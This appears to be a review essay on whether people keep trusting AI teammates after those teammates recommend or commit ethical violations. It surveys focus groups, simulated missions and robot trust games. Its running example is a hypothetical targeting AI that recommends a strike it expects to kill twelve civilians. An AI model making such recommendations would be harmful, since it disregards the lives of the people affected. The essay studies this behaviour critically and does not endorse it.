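# Trust in AI teammates that recommend unethical decisions: automation bias, rationalisation and judgement

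## Human-agent teams, trust and ethical violations

A human-agent team has at least one person and at least one artificial agent that has its own role and shares the team's goal. Researchers study such teams for use in military, medical and transport work. Much of the research is about how people come to trust an artificial teammate, what lowers that trust, and what people do once it has fallen.

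A hypothetical targeting team has three officers and an AI. The AI uses drone video and radio intercepts to find rocket launchers and recommends when to strike them, and one of the officers must approve each strike. The AI finds a launcher parked against an apartment block and recommends an immediate strike, which it estimates will kill twelve civilians in the building. The approving officer thinks the strike is wrong, tells her colleagues so and refuses to approve it. An hour later, she asks the AI where the next launcher is and sends a drone to the location it gives.

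A person may keep using an AI teammate, and perhaps keep trusting it, even after seeing it recommend something they consider seriously wrong.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports on focus groups with people who had done a team task with a simulated AI teammate that committed ethical violations. The participants thought worse of the AI and trusted it less, but they would still trust it to perform tasks.

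### What makes an AI a teammate

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, explain the difference between a tool and a teammate by comparing two machines on which a pilot's life might depend. An autopilot makes sophisticated decisions about stability, but the pilot sets its heading and altitude and can easily check the result. With an autonomous drone that flies as wingman on a dangerous mission, the pilot has to give up control and believe that the drone will help when needed. Lyons and colleagues expect a pilot who never worries about the autopilot to recoil from relying on the drone in this way.

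They list five requirements for a human-machine team: agency (the machine can act on its own authority), communication, a way for the person to understand what the machine intends, a shared mental model (a common picture of the task, the equipment and who does what), and interdependence. The targeting AI meets these requirements fairly well but is weakest on agency, because it cannot fire. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, call this arrangement "human-in-the-loop", meaning that nothing happens without a person's approval and the person has time to evaluate each recommendation.

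Other researchers define these teams differently. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, require at least one human and one artificial member, and the artificial member must act autonomously and be able to work with others towards common goals. A review of the experimental literature, also titled *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, adds that the agent must take on a unique role or set of tasks, and found 76 articles that qualified. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, reviewed the field's definitions and found no consistent one. Under the looser definitions, an AI that only makes recommendations still counts as a teammate.

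People who work with these systems also disagree about whether they are teammates. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of workers who used technology they considered intelligent; about a third thought of it as a teammate. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson warns that employees may feel devalued by the "teammate" label, and her recent work suggests that it may make them less willing to work with AI agents. Whether the officer sees the AI as a teammate or a tool could matter a good deal, because people expect goodwill from a teammate but only expect a tool to work. If she sees it as a tool, she may not feel let down by it at all.

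### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and could be harmed. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the most cited definitions of trust in AI. Reliance is the behaviour of following an agent's recommendation or leaving a task to it, whatever the person thinks of the agent.

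Trust and reliance often go together, but the officer could easily have one without the other. Suppose she is convinced that the AI finds launchers better than any human analyst, but her orders forbid its use near a national border. Near the border, she trusts the AI but does not rely on it. Now suppose she has come to think the AI is dangerous, but the analysts who used to find launchers have left and rockets are landing on a town nearby. She relies on the AI's locations because she has no others, even though she trusts it very little.

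*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) had already made this distinction for human colleagues. It defines trust slightly differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. People take a risk only when they act on that willingness. They also cooperate with colleagues they distrust, for instance when a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal or when they have no alternative.

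Their model uses a simple rule to predict behaviour from attitude. A person takes a risk only if her trust in the other party, T, is greater than the risk she sees in the situation, R. With invented numbers, say the officer's trust in the AI is 8 before the apartment-block recommendation and 5 after it. Sending a drone to a location the AI gives has a risk of 3, and approving a strike on the AI's recommendation has a risk of 7. Before the apartment-block recommendation she would do both, but afterwards she would only send the drone. An experimenter who recorded only her requests for locations would see no change, even though her trust had fallen by more than a third.

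Everett and colleagues review research in which people say they trust an AI system but then do not use it. They also cite newer evidence of the reverse, including a preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts for both. Trust questionnaires and observations of behaviour are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

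Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for people's attitude towards AI. They argue that genuine trust requires a trustee that can bear goodwill or respond to commitments, so people only rely on AI. Everett and colleagues reply that whether people *treat* AI systems as things to trust is a separate question, and the evidence is that they do. In another preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

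### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier writers had proposed up to ten characteristics that make someone trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three:

- Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence in some specific domain. It does not carry over automatically: a good analyst may be hopeless with an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor (the person doing the trusting) believes that the other party wants to do good to her, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to.
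- Integrity is the trustor's perception that the other party keeps to a set of principles that she finds acceptable.

Benevolence, on this definition, is goodwill toward the trustor, so an AI that protects the officer's unit by sacrificing twelve strangers may look thoroughly benevolent to her. But she would deny that it has integrity because she rejects its principle, such as destroying every launcher however many civilians are harmed, even if the AI applies that principle with perfect consistency. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about a party committed to profit whatever the consequences.

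Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and Mayer and colleagues discuss a case close to the officer's. A very able manager shows little integrity in dealings with others but looks after one employee, even at other people's expense. The employee has good reason to expect the favours to continue, but also reason to wonder when the manager will treat her like the others. Mayer and colleagues leave open whether she should trust the manager, and say that the answer depends partly on how readily she trusts people in general.

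### Performance trust and moral trust

Research on machines often divides trust into two kinds, instead of using the three grounds of ability, benevolence and integrity. Performance trust is trust in an agent's ability and reliability. Moral trust covers both benevolence and integrity, because it is trust in the agent's integrity, honesty and concern for others.

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire that measures performance trust and moral trust separately. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) describes the first version, in which participants rate an agent on 16 words or phrases, each from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). The average of eight ratings is the score for performance trust, which Malle and Ullman call capacity trust, and the average of the other eight is the score for moral trust. Participants who think a word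 makes no sense for the machine in question can tick "Does Not Fit", and the item then counts as missing. A moral trust score therefore leaves out people who think a machine cannot be "principled".

The second version of the questionnaire came from a sorting task. Malle and Ullman (2023) report in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* that 92 people sorted 41 trust-related terms into two to six groups they devised themselves. Although fewer groups would have been less work, 74% made four or more. The group names fell into five categories, including benevolence, and the questionnaire was expanded to twenty items to cover benevolence. The items below are selected from the full list in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), each shown beside the nearest of the three grounds.

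| Ground of trustworthiness | Subscale | Some of the items | Kind of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Competent | skilled, capable | Performance |
| Ability (roughly) | Reliable | dependable, consistent | Performance |
| Integrity | Ethical | principled, has integrity | Moral |
| Integrity | Transparent | sincere, candid | Moral |
| Benevolence | Benevolent | kind, has goodwill | Moral |

The fit is weakest for reliability. Mayer and colleagues treat unreliability as damaging to integrity, whereas Malle and Ullman class reliability under performance. An AI that always recommends unethical actions is consistent, so a participant could rate it as highly reliable while thinking it deeply unethical.

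There is little published evidence on how well the questionnaire separates the two kinds of trust. Malle and Ullman report that the subscales correlate highly, often above 0.5, and that statistical analysis of people's ratings usually finds two factors rather than five. In Ullman's dissertation, though, new information about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence ratings more than the others. The HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), a catalogue entry that checks how fully researchers have documented a scale, gives the second version 23% and notes that much of the detail is in the dissertation.

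*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), an experiment with a humanoid robot, shows the pattern that the questionnaire should be able to detect. After the robot violated participants' trust, their moral trust dropped significantly (p = 0.003), but their performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). However, technical problems left only 14 people in the analysis, so a real drop in performance trust could easily have failed to reach significance.

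### Mistakes and ethical violations

An ethical violation is an action or recommendation that breaks a moral standard held by the participants or the experimenters. It differs from a mistake, which is a failure of skill, although both can do the same damage.

Suppose the AI misreads the drone video, mistaking a delivery lorry for a launcher and reporting the apartment block as empty. The officer approves the strike, and twelve civilians die because of the AI's mistake. She now has a reason to doubt the AI's ability but no particular reason to doubt its aims. In the original case, the AI correctly identifies the launcher and counts the twelve civilians, but recommends the strike anyway. If a less scrupulous colleague approves it, twelve civilians also die, but this is a violation. The officer then has reason to doubt the AI's aims rather than its ability, because it recommended the strike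 despite having an accurate picture of the scene.

Kox and colleagues studied a drone's mistake by showing 64 civilians and 65 military personnel videos of searches through abandoned buildings in virtual reality. The drone flew ahead and reported whether it had detected danger, but halfway through each search its advice was wrong. Nothing in the set-up suggested malicious intent.

Other cases are harder to classify. If an AI never estimates civilian deaths, its software may have a gap, or somebody may have decided that those deaths do not count. A participant can mistake a scripted violation for a bug, in which case performance trust will fall for a reason the experimenter did not intend. The participant may also blame someone other than the AI. Mayer and colleagues describe employees who doubt a manager's integrity until they learn that the manager was acting on orders from above. The officer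 might likewise discover that the AI was applying a casualty limit set by headquarters. Lyons and colleagues report the more general idea that automation has no intentions, so people who find it benevolent are judging its designer.

### Calibrated trust and overtrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the agent is. Overtrust is more trust than the agent deserves, and undertrust is less. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call the corresponding behaviours misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, when they reject its capabilities.

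Both errors can do harm. Hobbs and Li describe a system that takes control of an F-16 to stop it from flying into the ground. It has saved 13 pilots since 2014, but one pilot in a study of trust in such a system thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

Whether trust is calibrated depends on the task. Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" If the AI's locations are right 95 times in 100 and the officer expects about that, her performance trust is calibrated, as it was before the apartment block. If she also assumes that the AI will keep hospitals off its target list, she is overtrusting it, and its record on locations doesn't support that assumption.

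Moral trust is harder to calibrate, because nobody can score an AI's principles the way they can score the accuracy of the locations it reports. Two officers who disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable in destroying a launcher could study the same record of recommendations and disagree about whether a given level of trust in the AI was calibrated or overtrust.

### Four readings of continued trust

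When people in the officer's position go on working with the AI, and tell researchers that they still trust it to do its job, there are at least four ways to read the result:

- Ethical violations do break trust, and what continues is mainly the work, as in *Towards Ethical AI*, where violations significantly lowered trust in the AI teammate and in the team but did not hurt the team's score.
- Continued trust is automation bias: people follow an automated cue in place of the evidence that contradicts it.
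- Continued trust is rationalisation: people find reasons after the fact that make staying with the AI look justified, when those reasons did not produce the choice.
- People judge competence and ethics separately, so that they withdraw moral trust and keep the performance trust that the AI has earned.

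## What happens to trust when an AI teammate acts unethically

Most of the direct evidence comes from three papers by overlapping groups of researchers. Claire Textor and eight colleagues published *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* in 2022. Everyone who wrote *Towards Ethical AI* also worked on that paper. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) tracked trust in an AI teammate from one mission to the next. Three of its six authors had worked on both of the other papers.

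| Research | What participants dealt with | What the AI did | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textor and colleagues, Study 1 | An AI described in scenarios | Recommended actions that kept or broke ethical principles | Trust in the AI and how ethical it seemed |
| Textor and colleagues, Study 2 | A simulated AI in a team task | Committed ethical violations, then apologised or denied responsibility | What participants said in focus groups afterwards |
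| *Towards Ethical AI* | An "autonomous teammate" in three simulated missions | Acted ethically or unethically once in each mission, then apologised or denied responsibility | Trust in the AI, the human partner and the team; how ethical the AI seemed; team score and time |
| Schelble and colleagues | A person playing an AI in three simulated missions | Acted ethically or unethically once in each mission | Monitoring, confidence and fear, after each mission; individual performance |

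In Schelble and colleagues' experiment, a person working for the researchers played the AI. The same was probably true in *Towards Ethical AI*, since the two experiments have the same kind of team, the same number of missions and the same single ethical or unethical action in each. The two papers may report the same sessions. Textor and colleagues' focus groups may also have come from those sessions, because their participants had just done a team task with an AI that apologised for its violations or denied them. Counting the three papers as independent results would be unwise.

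Having a person play the AI carries risks. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams and warned that people's reported attitudes can shift when an agent behaves inconsistently or follows its script unevenly. A person may also handle a task more flexibly than the AI systems of the time. That would make the "AI" look more capable, and could have sustained participants' trust in its abilities after they had judged it unethical.

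### Unethical recommendations in scenarios

Participants in Study 1 of Textor and colleagues responded to scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended what to do. Some recommendations followed a set of ethical principles and others violated them. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe the setting as military and give harm to civilians as an example of a violation, so the case of the officer and the apartment block is similar to the scenarios in the study.

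Violations affected both trust in the AI and judgements of how ethical it was. The type of violation, however, made a difference only to the judgements of ethicality. To see what this means, imagine one AI that recommends a strike on an occupied building and another that recommends lying to an ally, with participants rating both from 1 to 7. They might give the first AI 1.5 for ethicality and the second 3, but give both of them 3 for trust. (These numbers are invented.)

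If trust simply followed moral judgement, people should have lost more trust in the AI after the recommendation they thought was worse. One possible explanation is that people treat any violation as a sign that the AI does not share their principles, and lose about the same amount of trust whichever principle it broke. Trust ratings could also partly reflect the AI's ability, which participants may have had no reason to doubt in either case. Or the type of violation may affect trust, but by too little for the study to detect.

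Some evidence from other researchers also supports the basic effect. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a Swiss experiment, set in drone-operator training, in which people were more willing to accept an AI's advice when it followed ethical principles than when it disregarded them.

Scenarios leave out much of what makes the officer's position difficult. She has used the AI for some time, knows how often its locations are right and needs the next location soon. Someone who reads about an AI in a scenario knows little about it except what it has just recommended, so the recommendation probably affects their trust more than it would affect hers. The missions provide better evidence about people who have worked with the AI.

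### Three missions with an unethical teammate

*Towards Ethical AI* studied forty teams, each with two participants and one autonomous teammate. Every team completed three missions in a synthetic task environment, a simulation built to reproduce the demands of a real job. In each mission, the autonomous teammate took one ethical or unethical action and followed it with an apology or a denial.

The participants rated the unethical AI teammates as substantially more unethical than the ethical ones, and they trusted the unethical AI and the team as a whole significantly less.

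Little of the participants' distrust of the AI spread to their human partners. Kargarnovin and colleagues found that trust in the human partner held steady or rose while trust in the AI stayed low. Schelble and colleagues likewise found that the AI's ethics mostly made no difference to trust in the human partner. However, people whose AI had acted ethically felt less fear, paranoia and scepticism towards the other human, so some suspicion may have spread to the partner when the AI misbehaved. For the most part, though, participants seem to have blamed the teammate that had done wrong.

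The AI's ethics had no significant relationship with the team's mission score, and the unethical teammates had shorter times. However, forty teams is a small sample for showing that the AI's ethics had no effect on the score. If the researchers split the teams evenly, a simple comparison of the two groups of twenty would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, and would often miss a moderate one.

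The shorter times are harder to interpret. Participants who had stopped relying on the AI and were checking everything it did should have taken longer, so the shorter times could mean that participants carried on much as before. But unethical actions are often shortcuts. An AI that strikes without first warning the residents saves the minutes the warning would have taken, which could hide any extra time its teammates spent checking.

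A good score is also weak evidence that an AI has done its job ethically. If headquarters counted only the launchers destroyed, the officer's unit would score the same whether or not families were in the building.

Schelble and colleagues looked at individual rather than team performance and found no significant relationship between it and trust in either the AI or the human partner. They point out that this differs from earlier research, in which the AI had violated trust through incompetence. A plausible explanation is that people who trust an incompetent AI follow its bad advice and do worse, while people who trust a competent but unethical AI may still do well on any measure that ignores ethics.

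### Why apologies and denials did not repair trust

An agent apologises by acknowledging that it hurt or disadvantaged the other person, and denies by explicitly rejecting responsibility. Kox and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which expressing regret helped trust recover after a breach, so there was reason to expect that an apology from an AI might help.

Research on people gave a reason to test denials as well. In *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, Kim and colleagues showed participants a job candidate accused of a past violation of trust. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the violation concerned ability, but a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. This is plausibly because people think skills can improve but character mostly stays the same. A candidate who apologises for an accounting error may have learned from it, but one who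 apologises for fraud has admitted to being dishonest.

By this logic, a denial should have worked better for the unethical AI. But in *Towards Ethical AI*, neither strategy effectively restored trust, and Textor and colleagues' focus groups gave the same result. One likely reason the job interviews differed is that Kim and colleagues' participants only heard about the violation, so the candidate's denial could make them doubt that it had happened. Participants who have just watched an AI do something have much less reason to doubt that it did it.

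The experiment was also a hard test for any apology, because the unethical AI committed a new violation in every mission. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve components of an effective apology, including admitting what was morally wrong, resolving to do better ("reform") and then following through ("demonstration"). In its example, a waiter looking at his phone spills coffee over a customer's book, and he follows through by replacing the book and putting the phone away. The AI in the experiment apologised but then committed further violations, so by the third mission participants had evidence that its apologies meant nothing.

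*When Robots Say No* (2025) raises a similar problem with earlier robot research, in which repair strategies also failed to restore trust to its original level. The robot kept committing violations, so there may not have been time to repair trust before the next one.

It is also unclear how much teams would have trusted the AI without any attempt at repair, because it always followed its unethical action with an apology or a denial. These were not enough to restore trust, but trust could have been lower still if the AI had stayed silent.

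The cause an agent gives for its behaviour also seems to affect trust. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions during a navigation task. The robot then either blamed its own integrity, its own ability or something external, or gave no explanation. Blaming external factors repaired trust best and blaming integrity repaired it worst. An honest apology for an ethical violation usually has to blame integrity, so it is usually the least effective kind. If the targeting AI apologised by explaining that it had given the launcher more weight than the twelve residents, the officer would understand the recommendation better and would have a clearer reason to distrust the next one.

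That would not necessarily be a bad outcome. Harland and colleagues note that the other person can also use an apology to learn where the two parties' aims differ and to calibrate trust. If the AI still has the principles that led to its recommendation, an apology that restored the officer's moral trust would mislead her. Words can reasonably restore trust only if they are evidence that something has changed. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude from their review that trust repair works better when it rests on visible changes in behaviour. US Air Force pilots interviewed for *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (Lopez, Textor and colleagues, 2023) similarly expected an AI teammate to indicate that it was improving or planned to.

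Repair can also succeed for one part of an attitude and not another. Harland and colleagues mention an early study in which an apology made an agent likeable again but did less to restore people's belief in its intelligence. A single trust score could easily miss such a partial repair.

### Whether trust came back by the third mission

Schelble and colleagues measured trust in the AI after each of the three missions and found that it had returned to its Mission 1 level by Mission 3. This seems to contradict the failure of trust repair. The unethical AI had committed three violations by then. Kargarnovin and colleagues, summarising *Towards Ethical AI*, write that trust in such an AI "remained low even as experience accumulated".

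The contradiction may be only apparent, because trust was first measured after Mission 1, when the unethical AI had already acted unethically once. The "Mission 1 level" therefore cannot show how much participants would have trusted the AI before any violation. Suppose researchers first asked the officer about her trust on the evening after the apartment-block recommendation, when it had already dropped from 8 to 5. If it fell to 4 the next day and returned to 5 the day after, they could correctly report that it had recovered to its first measured level, even though it was still well below 8.

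Schelble and colleagues report that trust in "the AI teammate" recovered, but for half of the participants that teammate may have been an ethical one. An average recovery across all participants does not establish that trust recovered among those whose AI acted unethically. The invented ratings below show two ways the same average could arise.

| | After Mission 1 | After Mission 2 | After Mission 3 |
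|---|---|---|---|
| **If trust recovers in both groups** | | | |
| Ethical AI | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Unethical AI | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **If trust does not fully recover in the unethical group** | | | |
| Ethical AI | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Unethical AI | 4.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| **Average of the two groups, in either case** | 5 | 4.25 | 5 |

In both patterns, average trust dips and then recovers, but the unethical AI still ends with much less trust than the ethical one. So the recovery is compatible with the failure of apologies and denials, whichever pattern is true. But the patterns imply quite different things about people. In the lower one, participants trust the unethical AI less after three violations than after one, which is a sensible response to an AI that keeps doing wrong. In the upper one, they end up trusting it as much as they did after its first violation, even though it has committed two more.

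If trust did recover among people with an unethical AI, the AI's moral record can't explain it, because that record only got worse. People might have become used to the violations, seen more evidence that the AI was good at the task, or found a way to justify what it was doing. The recovery doesn't support any of these explanations over the others until it is clear that it happened in the unethical group.

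The two papers also measured slightly different things. Schelble and colleagues divided trust into monitoring, confidence and fear, and unethical actions had a significant effect on nearly all of their measures. A person can become less afraid of an AI because its behaviour no longer surprises them, without thinking any better of it. An officer who has learned that the AI always ignores civilians may be calmer about its recommendations in the third week than in the first, because she now knows to look for the civilians herself.

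### The trust that remained

The best-known finding comes from focus groups run by Textor and colleagues, in which participants trusted the AI less after its ethical violations, but in the researchers' words "it could still be trusted to perform tasks". Textor and colleagues describe the relationship between ethics and trust as nuanced and call for more research on how to repair trust after an ethical violation.

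A significantly lower trust score shows that trust fell, but not what people still trust the AI to do. If average trust falls from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale, everyone may have become a little less sure of the AI in every respect, or they may have lost all faith in its principles and none in its skill. The focus groups suggest something closer to the second possibility, because participants named a particular thing for which they would still trust the AI.

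Focus groups can show which views people hold, but not reliably how many people hold them. Participants hear one another's answers and may adjust their own, and a few confident speakers can steer the discussion. These participants were also looking back on a simulation in which the AI's victims were not real. Trusting such an AI with another task carries little risk, and by Mayer and colleagues' rule, even a little trust is enough if it exceeds the risk.

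A participant's remark that the AI can be trusted to perform tasks can also be interpreted in several ways. She may be predicting that it will perform them well, which is performance trust. She may mean that she would let it do them, perhaps under supervision. Or she may be defending her own behaviour, since she has just spent the session working with an AI she considers unethical and is now being asked about it.

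The AI's violations also damaged its reputation for competence somewhat. According to Kargarnovin and colleagues, they made participants in this research doubt the AI's judgement. People could doubt its judgement and still trust it to perform tasks if they distinguish between deciding what should be done and doing it. For example, the officer might still let the AI search for launchers but no longer want its opinion on which ones to destroy.

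### No direct test of automation bias

The three papers do not measure automation bias, so they cannot show whether it explains why these participants went on trusting a machine that had given them good reason not to. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between a weak form, in which people follow an automated cue without checking easily available evidence against it, and a strong form, in which they follow the cue even though they know about that evidence. To detect either form, an experiment needs to present a conflict between the AI's cue and other evidence, and record what the participant does.

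None of the three papers measures how often people followed the AI against the evidence. Study 1 of Textor and colleagues collected reactions to scenarios, and the focus groups collected opinions. The missions gave scores, times and ratings, but a team can get a good score by following an AI that is right or by ignoring one that is wrong. Schelble and colleagues' measure of monitoring comes closest, because people who feel no need to watch an AI are less likely to catch its errors, but it is still a measure of trust.

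Kahn (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measures reliance more directly. In a survey experiment, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries tried to identify a target. They then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could revise their answer. Participants relied on the algorithm too much if they abandoned a correct identification because of the algorithm's advice, and too little if they kept a wrong one when that advice was right. Kahn's findings are limited, but they suggest that military education and exposure to AI can affect how people use such advice. However, the advice was about the target's identity, and the algorithm had not done anything unethical beforehand.

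No experiment appears to have had an AI commit an ethical violation and then measured whether people follow its advice against contrary evidence. The review by Kargarnovin and colleagues does not use automation bias to explain why some trust remains after a violation. It does report that people under time pressure may rely on an AI's suggestions even while they judge the AI to be less useful. They might do the same when they judge it to be less ethical, but this is conjecture.

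### What an explanation has to account for

The best-supported finding is that trust falls when an AI teammate acts unethically. This appeared in scenarios, missions and focus groups, although mostly in the work of one circle of researchers. The evidence that some trust survives is weaker because it depends largely on what people said in the focus groups.

Participants clearly noticed the violations. They rated the unethical AI as much less ethical and trusted it less because of what it had done. This rules out the simplest explanation for their remaining trust, that they had not seen anything wrong.

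## The view that ethical violations break trust in machines

The simplest reading of the experiments on unethical AI teammates is that people trust the AI less because it has done wrong. On this view, people hold machines to moral standards and normally lose trust in a machine that violates those standards, so any trust that remains is the exception. A stronger version adds that a moral violation reduces trust more than a mistake that does the same damage.

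Research on people gives some reason to expect the stronger version. *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023) summarises the argument. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so one poor performance is weak evidence of incompetence. But people expect an honest person to be honest in every situation and a dishonest person to be honest only when it benefits them, so one dishonest act is strong evidence of dishonesty. If the officer reasoned this way about her AI, she could attribute a misread lorry to poor video, but a recommendation to strike a building that the AI had correctly counted as occupied would change what she expected of all its later recommendations.

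A fair test of this view has to compare a mistake and an ethical violation that are equally harmful. If an AI's mistake kills one civilian and its violation kills twelve, people may lose more trust after the violation only because more people died.

### A robot that keeps its coins

Rezaei Khavas and colleagues (2024), in *Do Humans Trust Robots that Violate Moral Trust?*, ran an online search game with 100 participants. They found that a moral violation by the robot reduced trust more than a performance violation of the same size and consequences.

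*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes an early version of the game, in which a person and a robot look for hidden targets over ten rounds.

| What the robot collects | Change in team score | Change in the robot's own score | How the robot should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 | Cooperative |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 | Incompetent |
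| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 | Selfish |

Red circles and pink triangles hurt the team equally, but the robot gains only from the triangles. The participant never watches the robot search. After each round she decides whether to accept or discard the robot's score, and only then learns what it collected. She therefore has to decide whether to trust the robot based on what it did in earlier rounds.

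A later version uses coins. Nagy borrowed it from a paper by the same group, then under review, which appears to be the 2024 article. At the end of each round, the person and the robot each choose whether to put their coins towards the team score or keep them. If both contribute, the game multiplies their two totals. A participant who contributes 3 coins gets nothing for them if an incompetent robot found none, because 3 × 0 = 0. She also gets nothing if a selfish robot found 4 coins and keeps them, because the team again scores 0.

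According to Nagy, the original experiment found that a robot's incompetence harmed performance trust more, while its selfishness harmed moral trust more and did more damage overall. Participants also contributed their coins less often when the robot was selfish. This matters because most of the evidence on unethical teammates consists of ratings rather than behaviour.

The difference in behaviour is puzzling at first, because a participant who expected the robot to carry on as before would earn nothing by contributing her coins in either case. Perhaps participants hoped that the incompetent robot would find something next time, but expected the selfish robot to keep making the same choice. Or they may have resented being cheated. Only resentment is a moral reaction in the strict sense, although predicting that the robot will stay selfish also depends on seeing its behaviour as a choice.

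The two violations may also be less equal than they look. In Nagy's version, the selfish robot found 3 to 5 coins in each round when it kept them, and participants could see the score the team had missed. The incompetent robot had nothing to share, so it denied them nothing. Some of the extra loss of trust could be disappointment about the missed points.

Nagy recruited 268 people for a new experiment with this game. The "robot" was a picture of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with scripted scores and messages. It cooperated for three rounds, then committed a violation in each of the last four. Selfishness again did more harm to moral trust and made people less willing to work with the robot in future. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), which appears to be the published version of the same experiment, reports the same result.

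Surprisingly, Nagy found no difference in performance trust between a robot that found no coins and a selfish one that found several in every round. Participants may have rated the selfish robot as less competent because they disliked its behaviour. But the questionnaire, the second version of Malle and Ullman's, counts "dependable" and "predictable" as performance items, and a robot that promises to cooperate and then keeps its coins is not dependable. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that moral violations lower people's opinion of a machine's skill.

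Two experiments with different set-ups fit the general pattern. The laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?* found that integrity violations reduced moral trust more, while competence violations affected performance trust. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise. Participants were more likely to retaliate when the robot's words made the broken promise a matter of integrity rather than competence and the robot then denied it.

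### An explosion caused by error or by choice

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, object that selfishness is an odd fault to give a robot, because a robot has no use for coins. They test a more realistic violation, in which the partner puts the mission ahead of the participant's safety.

Forty-four students acted as military scouts in a virtual forest and deserted village. Each followed a partner that could supposedly detect explosives. Half followed a four-legged robot they believed was autonomous, while the other half followed a human soldier and met the person playing him. In fact, an experimenter in the next room controlled the partner in both conditions.

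Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. The partner later gave one of two explanations. In the error explanation, it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the choice explanation, it said it had advised the quickest route because time was short, knowing that this put the participant in danger. Each participant heard one explanation in each of two missions.

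The participants rated the partner three times, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages below combine the human and robot partners.

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error** | | | |
| Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice** | | | |
| Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
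| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before the explanation, participants could not know why the explosion had happened, and the ratings in the two conditions were nearly the same. Benevolence and integrity ratings returned almost to their starting levels when participants learned that the explosion was an error. When they learned that it was a choice, benevolence ratings fell further and integrity ratings stayed about the same.

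The results were similar for the robot and the human. Kox and colleagues had expected a difference, because earlier research suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Participants seem to have judged both by their intentions, as we would expect if people hold machines to moral standards. But each group had only 22 people, and both partners were virtual characters that gave the same recorded-sounding instructions over a headset, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

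Some of the gap between error and choice may also come from how the partner spoke about the explosion rather than from what caused it. The error explanation began with an admission of failure, which may have worked as an apology, and some participants blamed the sensor rather than the partner. The choice explanation was closer to a justification.

The choice also endangered the participant, whereas the officer's AI endangers strangers, so its recommendation need not make the officer doubt its goodwill towards her. The integrity ratings are the better guide to her case. After the choice explanation, they were still 0.9 below their starting point.

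It is less clear whether these ratings would affect what people do. Participants liked the partner less when it had chosen the dangerous route, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. *Red or Blue Door* (2024) describes an attempt to measure behaviour directly. In a virtual maze, 75 people could follow or ignore a drone's advice after it had harmed them, either by mistake or deliberately. So few followed the advice that the researchers could not carry out their planned analysis.

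### The Air Force trust games

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a game called Checkmate. The participant plays a banker who lends money to a "runner". The runner earns money by collecting boxes in a virtual maze, then decides how much to send back. The runner is either a person or a robot, but its behaviour is prerecorded in both cases.

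In the third and fourth of five rounds, the runner commits one of three violations:

- In the ability violation, it runs into buildings and wanders into areas without boxes.
- In the integrity violation, it collects as many boxes as before but returns less than it promised.
- In the benevolence violation, it mostly collects red boxes, whose earnings it cannot share with the banker.

The banker gets back the same share of her loan in each case. If she lends $6 and the runner returns half, she loses $3 whether the runner was clumsy, broke its promise or looked after itself.

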